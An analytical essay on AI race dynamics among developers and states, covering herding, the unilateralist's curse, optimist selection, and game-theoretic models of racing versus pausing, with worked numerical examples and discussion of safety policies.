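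In the standard example, a new kind of AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Developers decide one after another whether to release it. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 60% of the time, and sees what earlier developers did but not their test results. The developer releases the AI if it thinks the AI is probably safe, and holds back if it thinks the AI is probably dangerous. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

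The first developer follows its test. So does the second, because a test that contradicts the first developer's decision leaves the evidence balanced. If both release, the third developer can infer that both tests indicated safety, which makes the probability that the AI is safe 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%. If its own test indicates danger, that cancels one of the earlier results and leaves a 60% probability of safety, so it releases anyway. It would have released whatever its test showed, so the fourth developer learns nothing from its decision. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is every developer after it.

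If the first two tests disagree, they cancel out and the third developer starts afresh. The chain therefore settles with the first pair of developers whose tests agree. Both tests in a pair are wrong with probability 0.16 and both are right with probability 0.36, so the chance of settling on the wrong answer is

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52, or about 31%.

The chance of herding on the wrong answer stays at 31% however many developers join. The chain has an 89% chance of settling within the first six decisions, after which further tests no longer affect what developers decide. If developers shared their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 15% of the time with 25 tests and about 2% with 101. Sharing would make little difference with five tests, because the majority would still be wrong about 32% of the time. With only a few leading companies, then, herding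 would do most harm if it continued through many releases that all bore on the same question, such as whether a training method produces controllable AI.

A cascade is also fragile, because even fifty releases may be based on only two tests. If somebody published a test that was right 80% of the time and the result was "dangerous", the probability of danger would rise to 64%. Developers would then hold back from releasing, including those whose own tests had indicated safety.

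In the example, releasing a dangerous AI and holding back a safe one are equally bad mistakes. Suppose instead that each developer would release only if it were at least 75% sure of safety. The first would hold back even after a reassuring test, which would make it only 60% sure. The second would therefore learn nothing from the first's decision and would be in the same position, as would each developer after it. All of them would hold back, even if most of their tests were reassuring. Herding can therefore produce needless caution as well as recklessness.

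A release is informative only if a worrying test would have prevented it. An optimist that always races would have released anyway, so its rivals should learn nothing from its decision. If the first two developers are optimists of this kind and the third developer's own test indicates danger, the third should put the probability of danger at 60%. If it mistakes the optimists for careful developers, it will instead put the probability of safety at 60% and release. Disagreement therefore protects against herding only when developers know about it.

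### Whether AI companies herd

The evidence that AI companies herd in this way is thin. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) come close to the subject in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that, because governments haven't agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, AI companies and safety organisations have set the limits themselves, and have used talk of an arms race with China to justify loose ones. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks people accept in ordinary life. But their claim is about a bias that the whole industry shares, and companies could all have that bias without inferring anything from one another's releases.

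If companies did adopt similar safety thresholds, this would be weak evidence of herding too, because they face the same commercial pressures and could arrive at similar limits independently. A developer may also match a rival's pace without changing its estimate of the risk, because matching gives it the best payoff. This is the case for a developer between the two thresholds in the game.

The adversarial collaboration provides some indirect evidence that people in this debate learn from one another's conclusions. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, not that they would simply defer to their peers. Cascades start with that inference, but the participants were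 forecasters predicting their own reactions, and none was deciding whether to release an AI.

It would be stronger evidence if a company relaxed a safeguard because a rival had released a similar AI, even though the company's own tests were no more reassuring than before. Outsiders could rarely confirm this without seeing the company's internal discussions.

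## Do the most optimistic developers race hardest?

Developers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ widely, and argument does little to narrow the differences. Each developer can race without the others' consent, so the lowest estimate may matter more than the average. If everyone had to consent, the most worried developer could prevent a race. Optimist selection is the tendency for those who most underestimate a risk to be the ones who take it. It can happen even when everyone is careful and well-meaning, as long as their estimates vary and any one of them can expose everyone to the risk.

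### Why the lowest estimate decides

In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and had not, but their restraint did not stop the rabbits from multiplying into one of the country's most hated pests. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the story in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate the problem in their title.

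Their model has several agents who all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can carry out a certain project alone. Nobody knows the project's true value. Each agent's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Suppose that the project is harmful and that each agent has a probability q of mistaking it for a good one. The probability that at least one of N agents goes ahead is

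1 − (1 − q)^N.

The probability that at least one agent goes ahead rises towards certainty as the number of agents, N, grows. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each agent's probability of going ahead, q, is about 16%. The probability that at least one does so is then about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

None of these agents is biased, since their errors average out to zero. The group still acts too often, because the agent with the highest estimate of the project's value decides whether it goes ahead. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Good projects don't have this problem, because if one or two agents are too cautious, another will probably go ahead.

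Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to AI and warn that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. Most of the 72 probably never had the money to compete with today's leading companies, so the number of developers that could take the risk for everyone is much smaller.

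### A worked example with five developers

Suppose the actual risk of catastrophe from racing is 15%, and each developer independently forms an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5% and 25%, so the estimates are correct on average. In the two-developer game, a developer that perceives a risk below the lower threshold of 7.5% races whatever its rival does. Each developer has a 12.5% chance of being that optimistic.

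| Number of developers | Expected lowest estimate | Chance that at least one is below 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 48.7% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 73.7% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 93.1% |

With five developers, the chance that at least one races whatever the others do is about 49%. If all five acted on the average of their estimates, that average would fall below 7.5% only about 0.08% of the time. Each developer's information and judgement are the same in both cases, but racing is about 600 times as likely when each decides for itself. One racer may also lead the rest to race, because a developer whose estimate is between the two thresholds races if its rival does.

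The 7.5% threshold comes from a two-player game in which racing multiplies a developer's odds of winning by four. Adding players raises the threshold. If five equally capable developers all pace, each has odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of winning. If one of them races, its odds rise to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Racing is then worth 0.5 × (1 − 5p) and pacing 0.2, so a developer races if it puts the risk, p, below 12%. The chance that at least one of the five puts it that low is 88%.

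The example also assumes that developers make their mistakes independently. In reality they read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and watch one another's releases. Correlated errors make it less common for one developer to be much more optimistic than the rest, but more common for the whole group to be wrong together. If all five held exactly the same estimate, the chance of a race would fall from 49% to 12.5%, because there would in effect be only one opinion. The chance of a race under the group's average would rise from 0.08% to 12.5%, because averaging identical estimates does not reduce their error.

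A bias that everyone shares is more dangerous. If it lowers every estimate by five percentage points, the estimates lie between 0% and 20%, while the actual risk is still 15%. There is then a 90% chance that at least one of the five estimates falls below 7.5%, and a 17% chance that their average does.

### Optimism about one's own choices

The same kind of selection can operate inside a single developer. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, studies rational people who start from different priors and each choose the action they think most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they overestimated than one whose chances they underestimated, so they tend to be over-optimistic about the action they choose.

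A developer choosing a safety method would face this problem. Suppose it has three methods, each of which would really leave a 15% risk, and its independent estimates of those risks lie anywhere between 5% and 25%, as before. It picks the method with the lowest estimate, which is 10% on average, while its estimates for the other two average 17.5%. If its rival reasons in the same way and picks a different method, each developer will typically think its own AI carries a 10% risk and its rival's 17.5%. Each would then have the extra motive to win that Tan calls the saviour premium, although the two developers are equally safe and neither is vain.

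Van den Steen also finds that such people tend to credit success to their own choices and blame failure on outside factors. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), he shows that these biases hinder learning. A developer whose AI misbehaved might therefore blame the incident on bad luck and keep using the same method. These results are theoretical, and he did not study AI companies.

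### What happens among business founders

Economists have found optimist selection among people who start ordinary businesses. *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2006) describes people who each have an idea for a company and a paid job they could keep. On average, they estimate the value of their ideas correctly. But only those who think their idea is worth more than their job leave to pursue it, so founders as a group overestimate their ideas.

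The model predicts that founders who gave up better jobs will be more over-optimistic, because they would only leave for a venture they rated more highly. It predicts the same of founders with poor information, because they make larger errors. A survey of French founders, matched with their companies' later tax records, was consistent with both predictions. Founders with more education and those developing their own idea tended to be more optimistic, while those who took over an existing business tended to be less optimistic.

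Both conditions hold in AI. Leading researchers have very well-paid alternatives, and nobody has any experience of building a superintelligence.

Other evidence points the same way:

- De Meza and Southey (1996), in *The borrower's curse*, argue that excessively optimistic people dominate new entrants, which would help explain why so many small businesses fail.
- Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship* cites a survey of 6,000 American entrepreneurs, who were more likely to be optimistic than people with similar backgrounds.
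- Innovation Growth Lab summarises a 1999 experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo in which people decided whether to enter a market. Entrants as a group lost money in 6% of rounds when chance set their ranking, and in 42% when their own skill did.
- Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2019), in *Curb your enthusiasm*, measured people's optimism while they were still employees. Among those who later worked for themselves, the more optimistic half earned some 30% less than the rest.

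The last finding is especially useful because the measure of optimism predates the business, so the poor earnings can't have affected it.

These studies concern optimism about profits, though, and a founder can expect to make a fortune while fearing that the technology will end in disaster. Optimists' companies also tended to grow less, fail sooner and make less money, according to an abstract of an earlier version of *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs*. A founder who overestimates demand runs out of cash, but one who underestimates the risk of an AI catastrophe loses nothing by it until the catastrophe happens and harms everybody. Competition can therefore drive out founders who overestimate demand without driving out those who underestimate catastrophe risk.

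### Who enters, who gets funded and who leaves

If optimist selection affects AI developers, it could do so through who founds companies, who invests in them and who stays on staff.

Recent founders include both optimists and pessimists. LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, is sceptical about AI doom. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month launched a company called Safe Superintelligence, a name that reflects his concern about the danger. Musk says he joined the race because it would happen without him. The theory of business founders doesn't cover that motive, since people don't usually start businesses for fear of what other businesses might do. But people who think such AI is too dangerous to build don't appear on any list of developers, so founders could be strongly selected for optimism with little public evidence of it.

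Investors have reason to correct a founder's optimism only when it would cost them money. De Meza and Southey treat banks as well informed, and Landier and Thesmar assume realistic investors, who give optimists short-term loans and take control if the business goes badly. But even investors who judged the risk of catastrophe accurately would gain little by avoiding a reckless developer, because a catastrophe would harm them just as much if they had not invested.

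Investors don't seem to insist on optimism about the danger. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 without a product, and Amodei's estimate of 25% has not stopped Anthropic from preparing a share sale. Investors do care about profit, and a developer that paces itself will usually make its profits later, so funding may favour speed directly, whatever a developer believes about the danger. Public money could make this worse. Coelho, de Meza and Reyniers (2004), in *Irrational exuberance, entrepreneurial finance and public policy*, argue that if founders are too optimistic, the usual case for expanding lending to start-ups reverses. A government that subsidises AI developers would have to consider the same objection.

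Staff departures can make average risk estimates diverge between companies that started with the same beliefs. Suppose companies A and B are the same size, and their staff hold estimates of catastrophe risk spread evenly between 5% and 25%, so that both average 15%. If everyone at A who puts the risk above 20% moves to B, A's average falls to 12.5% and B's rises to 16.5%, though nobody has changed their mind. If those staff leave the industry instead, A's average still falls but no other developer's rises.

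Several departures from OpenAI fit this pattern. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and moved to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left the same spring after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. Coxon's resignation in protest in September 2026 is closer to the second pattern.

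The atomic bomb is an older precedent. The physicist Joseph Rotblat started Britain's bomb project because he feared that Germany was building a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's paper, he left after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

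But many worried people stay. Hubinger still works at Anthropic and Williams at OpenAI, and Christiano has joined OpenAI's board. For people like Nanda, who stays at Google DeepMind to reduce the risk, a high estimate is a reason to stay. People also leave for better pay, or because they distrust a particular manager. The public statements of a handful of people are not enough for a proper test, which would compare the estimates of those who left with those of people who stayed.

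### Three objections

The optimists may be right. In the example, the actual risk was 15% by assumption, and the lowest of five estimates was too low 97% of the time. If the actual risk were 5%, the same five estimates would all be too high and the lowest would be the most accurate. The curse is a problem only if the project is harmful, and developers disagree about whether it is. An estimate lower than those of equally informed rivals is some evidence of a mistake, but not proof.

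The historical record also favours the optimists more than the theory suggests. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that lone mavericks often brought about what people now regard as progress, and the blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies often discouraged independent action too strongly, so a bias towards acting alone could have been a useful corrective. Neither reply shows that the benefits outweighed the harms. However, the record is a poor guide for AI, because societies could learn from the mavericks' mistakes they survived, but a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.

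Some heads of AI companies who say the risk of catastrophe is high, including Amodei and Musk, are racing too. Their motives may include fear of a less worried rival, but not a low estimate of the danger. This counts against the simple claim that whoever worries least races hardest. A few optimists may still be setting a pace that the others match, but the public record can't confirm this because the heads who might be the optimists have published no numerical estimates of the risk.

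Finally, a developer's position in the race may matter more than its beliefs. Suppose that a leader would beat a laggard nine times in ten if both paced, and that racing again multiplies a developer's odds by four. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 31%. If only the leader races, its chance rises from 90% to just 97%, so it has much less to gain. The general formula for the lower threshold becomes

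(chance if it races − chance if it paces) / (chance if it races × (1 + D)),

where D is the cost of a catastrophe, still 4. This gives a threshold of 13.5% for the laggard and 1.5% for the leader.

A laggard that puts the risk at 10% would therefore always race, while a leader that puts it at only 2% would pace if the laggard did. Anyone who inferred their beliefs from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that the laggard was less worried. A developer can also be in front because of its access to money, chips and skilled researchers, regardless of how it judges the danger.

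### Deferring to the group

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity. Under this principle, people who want what is best for everyone, and who could each take a shared risk alone, should be less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

One remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding, although experiments with forecasters suggest that this often leaves the disagreement in place. Another remedy needs no communication. Each agent imagines that its own estimate is the most favourable, because its decision makes a difference only in that case, and asks what the true value would probably be if this were so. Sensible bidders similarly protect themselves from the winner's curse by bidding less than their own estimates.

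In the five-developer example, the lowest estimate is on average 6.7 percentage points below the actual risk. A developer that estimates the risk at 7%, and has no other information, should therefore reason that if its estimate is the lowest of the five, the actual risk is probably closer to 14%. It would then no longer race against rivals that pace. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse affects only agents who act on their own estimate without asking why nobody else has acted. Business founders appear to act this way, and it is unclear whether AI developers are any better.

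The agents can also keep their own opinions and defer only in their actions, for instance by following a majority vote. In the example, a majority of five developers would have estimates below 7.5% only 1.6% of the time. Similarly, in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

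A vote among developers would inherit the bias in who became a developer. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that some people may be unable to take a risk because they thought it a bad idea and never developed the means. If only organisations with estimates below 15% chose to build advanced AI, the chance that a majority of five such developers fall below 7.5% would be 10%, over six times as high as before. A wider vote might correct this, and they raise the possibility of including everyone the decision affects, which for AI would be everyone alive.

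Deferring to the more cautious developer also does harm when that developer overestimates the risk. The two-developer game leaves out this harm because its prize is worth as much after a delay. Suppose instead that pacing delays new medicines and other benefits, reducing the prize's value from 1 to 0.7. The two developers' combined payoff is then 0.7 if both pace and 1 − 9p if both race, where p is the actual risk. If p is 2% and they pace because they defer to a mistaken estimate of 15%, they get 0.70 instead of 0.82, a loss of 0.12. If p is 15% and they race because the optimist prevails, they get −0.35 instead of 0.70, a loss of 1.05.

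In this case, a mistake by the optimists does almost nine times as much harm as a mistake by the cautious, so deferring to the cautious is better if there is at least about a 10% chance that they are right. A longer delay or a milder catastrophe would raise that threshold.

The group's decision rule also matters. If every developer had to consent before work resumed after a pause, the decision would depend on the highest of the five estimates, which averages 21.7% in the example. The curse would then be reversed, and the group would tend to be too cautious. This can happen in the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can block a resolution that the others think would do good. A majority vote avoids both extremes because the decision depends on the median estimate.

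A vote still depends on the losers accepting the result. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine five nations, each able to carry out a geoengineering project (a deliberate, large-scale change to the environment) that would affect the whole world. Four promise to abide by a vote. The fifth wants to take part but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that the other four might fairly exclude it. But excluding an AI developer from a vote would not stop it from racing, and the developer with the lowest estimate of the risk has the least reason to defer to the others' caution.

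## What does a worried developer do when its rival is not worried?

If the least worried developer will not defer to the others, a worried developer has a hard choice even when each knows what its rival believes. It can join a race it considers dangerous, or hold back and probably lose to the rival it trusts least. Misjudging a rival's beliefs causes further trouble.

### Joining the race or pacing alone

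In the two-developer game, an optimist that perceives a 2% risk of catastrophe races regardless of what its rival does. A pessimist that perceives a 15% risk would pace if its rival did, but it races against this optimist. Pacing alone would, by its own estimate, reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the optimist would still win four times in five. It would also reduce the pessimist's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 20%. With a safe win valued at 1 and a catastrophe at −4, the pessimist would gain 0.12 from the lower risk and lose 0.225 from the lower chance of winning.

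A pessimist that perceives a 30% chance of catastrophe paces. By pacing alone, it expects to gain 0.24 from removing six points of risk and to lose 0.15 because its chance of a safe win falls from 35% to 20%. Even if it is right about the danger, its restraint only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 24%. If both developers had paced, there would have been no risk.

The result changes if the developers are not equally capable or if there are more than two. The table keeps the actual risk at 30% and assumes, as before, that racing multiplies a developer's odds of winning by four. The leader would win nine times in ten if both developers made the same choice.

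| The developer that paces alone | Catastrophe if everyone races | Catastrophe if it paces alone | Perceived risk above which it paces alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of two | 30% | 9.2% | 5.7% |
| One of two equals | 30% | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| One of five equals | 30% | 28.2% | 32.4% |
| Laggard of two | 30% | 29.2% | 35.1% |

A worried leader can do a lot of good by pacing alone, because it may still win, but a worried laggard can do almost none. A leader that perceives a 6% risk of catastrophe would therefore pace even if its rival races, while a laggard that perceives a 30% risk would race.

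### How much lone restraint achieves in other models

The most pessimistic answer comes from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to arrive gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the baseline country arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse and war as well as loss of control. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

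(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If c is larger than that, the countries face a coordination game, in which each prefers the baseline path as long as the other takes it too. With x at 0.2, a prize gap of 1 and c at four times the perceived risk, c exceeds the gain when the perceived risk is above 7.5%. This threshold happens to equal the lower one in the two-developer game.

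There is no counterpart to the upper threshold, because both countries bear c in full even if the cautious one wins. A country can't reduce the danger by holding back when its rival accelerates, so it accelerates too, however large it thinks c is. One unworried country is therefore enough to start a race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, and list differing perceptions among the limitations of their model.

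Roussel and colleagues give more weight to restraint by one side alone, because in their model the danger depends on who wins. They fix the risk from racing at 15% and vary the perceived harm of losing control, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. They describe four "strategic worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, each state pauses only if the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table shows each world's boundaries under their formulas, for a winner-takes-all race with low technological uncertainty.

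| Strategic world | Cost of lost control, equal states | Cost of lost control, leader with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

Suppose the cost is 2 and the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both states raced or both paused. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%, yet the leader still prefers to pause. The chance of catastrophe is then 5%, compared with 15% if both raced.

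The laggard in this example fears a catastrophe as much as the leader does, so one state can hold back alone even when both agree about the danger. The formulas also allow for disagreement, since each state compares its own perceived cost of a catastrophe with its own switching points. If two equal states put that cost at 12 and 1, the first pauses, the second races, and the risk falls only from 15% to about 12%.

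Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They cite opinion polls, a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause that gathered over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed that November at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. This is reasonable evidence that average concern has grown, but it doesn't show that the least worried state has become more worried. In an unequal contest, that state may decide whether there is a race.

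Their model also suggests that making losing less bad could slow a race. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the prize's value, the two switching points for equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9, so a state would pause at a lower level of worry.

### One cautious developer among three

In both models, two players each choose either to race or to hold back. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three equal developers that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. By doing more research, a developer gets its most advanced AI sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. Every developer's research adds to the danger, whether or not that developer wins, and a catastrophe caused by one destroys what all of them have.

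Gan sets up the model so that racing developers spend half their computing power on such research. At that speed the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One developer then cuts its research while the other two respond in their own interest.

| Research share of the cautious developer | Research share its rivals choose | Catastrophe if one developer holds back | Catastrophe if all three do | Share of the full reduction achieved |
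|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The first row shows the research share that would be best for the three developers jointly, which is almost none. Even at that level, one developer's restraint reduces the danger only about a quarter as much as a rule binding all three would. Most of that reduction doesn't depend on the rivals slowing down. If they had carried on at 50%, Gan's formula for the combined danger would give a probability of about 61%. Removing one of three sources of danger therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points, and the rivals' slowing accounts for the other four.

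Rivals don't always slow down in response. When one developer falls back, each of the others becomes more likely to win the prize. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a developer whose chance of winning is below one half also gains more from each extra month of lead as its chance rises, because the contest is becoming closer. That is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that, for a small cut by one of N equal developers, the others slow down if

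prize / value of the company without the prize > N(N − 2),

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two developers the right side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three the prize must be worth more than 3 times the rest of the company, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. In Gan's main example the ratio is exactly 3, so a small cut by one developer produces no response, although a near-total stop does slow the others.

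The percentages depend on illustrative inputs, and the developers in Gan's model all know the danger. A less worried rival would see less value in delay and would probably already be going faster. Gan doesn't estimate how such a rival would respond to another developer's restraint.

### Racing in order to reduce the risk

So far, a worried developer has raced because it wants the prize, but it may also race because it believes that doing so makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it puts the risk from its own AI at 5% and the risk from its rival's at 30%, and expects the rival to race. If it races too, each AI has an even chance of coming first, so it expects a 17.5% chance of catastrophe. If it paces, the rival wins four times in five, and it expects a 24% chance. Racing is safer by its own estimates, so it would race even if it cared nothing for the prize.

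In the game, this argument works whenever a developer thinks its own AI is less than 60% as dangerous as its rival's. If there are five equal developers and the other four race, the threshold rises to about 71%, because a developer that paces alone then achieves less.

Both developers can reason this way, but they can't both be right. Suppose each thinks its own AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and its rival's carries 30%, when the actual risk from either AI is 30%. Both race, each expecting a 17.5% chance of catastrophe, but the actual chance is 30%. If both had paced, the chance would have been zero.

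A little vanity is enough to produce this result. In the earlier example, two developers each choose the most promising of three equally risky safety methods, and each typically puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 17.5%. The first figure is 57% of the second, so each concludes, by a narrow margin, that racing reduces the danger. In fact both AIs carry a 15% risk, and either developer would have reduced the danger by pacing.

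The argument also applies only to a rival that races. If the rival paces, racing creates a risk where there was none, so a developer that races purely to reduce the risk should stop as soon as its rival does. But the developer that puts the risk from its own AI at 5% would keep racing for the prize, because its estimate is below the lower threshold of 7.5%. If it put that risk at 10%, it would race only if its rival did.

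### Who has argued "better us than them"

Many influential people have said that their side must win, but they don't all mean that its AI would be safer. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect examples. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published the claim that the greatest risk of AI is China achieving global AI dominance. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win.

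These arguments are mostly about who would control a powerful AI that works as intended. In the game, they lower the loser's payoff. If losing to a rival were as bad as winning is good, that payoff would be −1 instead of 0, and the two thresholds would rise from 7.5% and 23.1% to 15% and 37.5%. A pessimist that perceives a 30% risk would then race if its rival raced, even though it was as worried about misalignment as before.

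Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that a lone pause could make the world more dangerous if other companies moved ahead without strong safeguards, because the least careful companies would then decide how fast AI advanced and those that had paused could no longer do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time magazine that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

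By Anthropic's own account, no developer has yet faced this situation, so the argument is a prediction. It would be false in the two-developer game if both AIs were equally dangerous, because one developer's pacing always removes some of the risk. There are three ways it could still be true:

- Anthropic's AI might really be much safer than its rivals'. Outsiders can't easily check this, and each of its rivals may believe the same of its own.
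- The loss of Anthropic's safety research might make its rivals' AI more dangerous. With two equal developers, the rival's risk would have to rise by a quarter, from 30% to 37.5%, to cancel the benefit of lone pacing. With five, a rise to about 32% would be enough.
- A complete pause might leave Anthropic with no chance of winning. If only the winner's AI could cause a catastrophe, the pause would then remove none of the danger, so even a small loss of safety research would make matters worse.

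The last point depends on who can cause a catastrophe. If every developer's research adds to the danger, as in Gan's model, a developer that pauses removes its own contribution even though it drops out of the race. The argument for staying in the race also becomes stronger as the number of serious rivals grows.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes another reason for Anthropic's change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced expensive precautions or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A promise to pace alone can thus lead a worried developer to understate the risk of its own AI, even though the promise depends on that estimate. A rule that bound every developer would create the same incentive unless somebody else assessed the risk.

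### Changing the rival's choice

A worried developer may be able to influence its rival. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary, and so create the race it feared. They take no position on whether to race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no real opponent is certain to do so.

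How far this applies depends on how much risk the rival perceives. In the game, a rival that perceives a 10% risk paces if the other developer does, while one that perceives a 2% risk races either way.

Anthropic cites its own experience as evidence that a developer can influence its rivals by example. Its announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, published in September 2023. But the Bletchley Park summit, held about six weeks after that first policy, may have prompted them too. Publishing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down.

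A developer can also threaten to match its rival. An optimist that perceives a 2% risk expects a payoff of 0.72 from racing against a developer that paces, 0.50 if both pace and 0.41 if both race, so it would rather both pace than both race. If each developer can see what the other is doing and change course, the optimist should pace when it sees at least a 71% chance that the pessimist would catch up before the race is decided.

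RAND's model gives a similar result when the two countries choose repeatedly. Both can keep developing steadily if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Abraham and colleagues find that this works when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady development is better for both in the meantime than mutual acceleration. Each country must also be able to detect when the other accelerates.

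The threat to race if its rival races is more useful to a mildly worried developer than to a very worried one. A pessimist that perceives a 15% risk would carry out the threat, because racing is its best reply to a racing rival. One that perceives a 30% risk would do better to pace even then, so an optimist that knows this can ignore the threat. Matching also fails if the optimist thinks delay makes the prize much less valuable. If pacing reduces the prize's value from 1 to 0.7, the optimist expects 0.35 when both pace, less than the 0.41 it expects when both race.

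An appendix to Anthropic's policy now contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic describes them as a way to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is close to conditional restraint, and Anthropic, like the countries in RAND's analysis, needs a reliable way to observe its rivals.

States could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries, a harsher option proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. In the game, sabotage would lower a racer's chance of beating a pacer. An optimist that perceives a 2% risk would stop racing against a pacing rival if it believed sabotage would cut that chance from 80% to below about 56%, even if it became no more worried about AI. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that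 better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large data centres that are easy to attack. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missile strikes would remain, and those could lead to nuclear war.

A worried developer could instead offer its rival a larger share of the prize. Suppose a pessimist at 30% and an optimist at 2% agree to pace, and the optimist will receive 75% of the prize whoever wins. The optimist expects 0.75, slightly more than the 0.72 it could get by racing against a developer that paces. The pessimist expects 0.25, compared with −0.76 if it paces alone. Once the shares are fixed, the optimist gains nothing by winning, so it has no reason to race in secret. But the deal depends on the winner giving its rival the agreed share after building the most powerful technology in the world, when nobody may be able to force it to.

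## What happens when developers misjudge how worried their rivals are?

In most of the examples so far, a worried developer knew how worried its rival was. Real developers have to guess from interviews, staff letters and product launches. In the two-developer game, a wrong guess can start a race that neither developer wants.

### How much suspicion restraint can survive

Suppose both developers put the risk of catastrophe at 15%. Each then does best by copying its rival. If each knows the other's estimate and expects its rival to hold back, both hold back and each expects a payoff of 0.50. But suppose each suspects the other of being an unconditional racer, which races whatever its rival does.

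If the rival paces, a developer gains 0.30 by pacing too, because it gets 0.50 instead of 0.20. If the rival races, pacing costs it 0.105, because it gets −0.28 instead of −0.175. Pacing is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the rival is an unconditional racer is below

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.105) = 74%.

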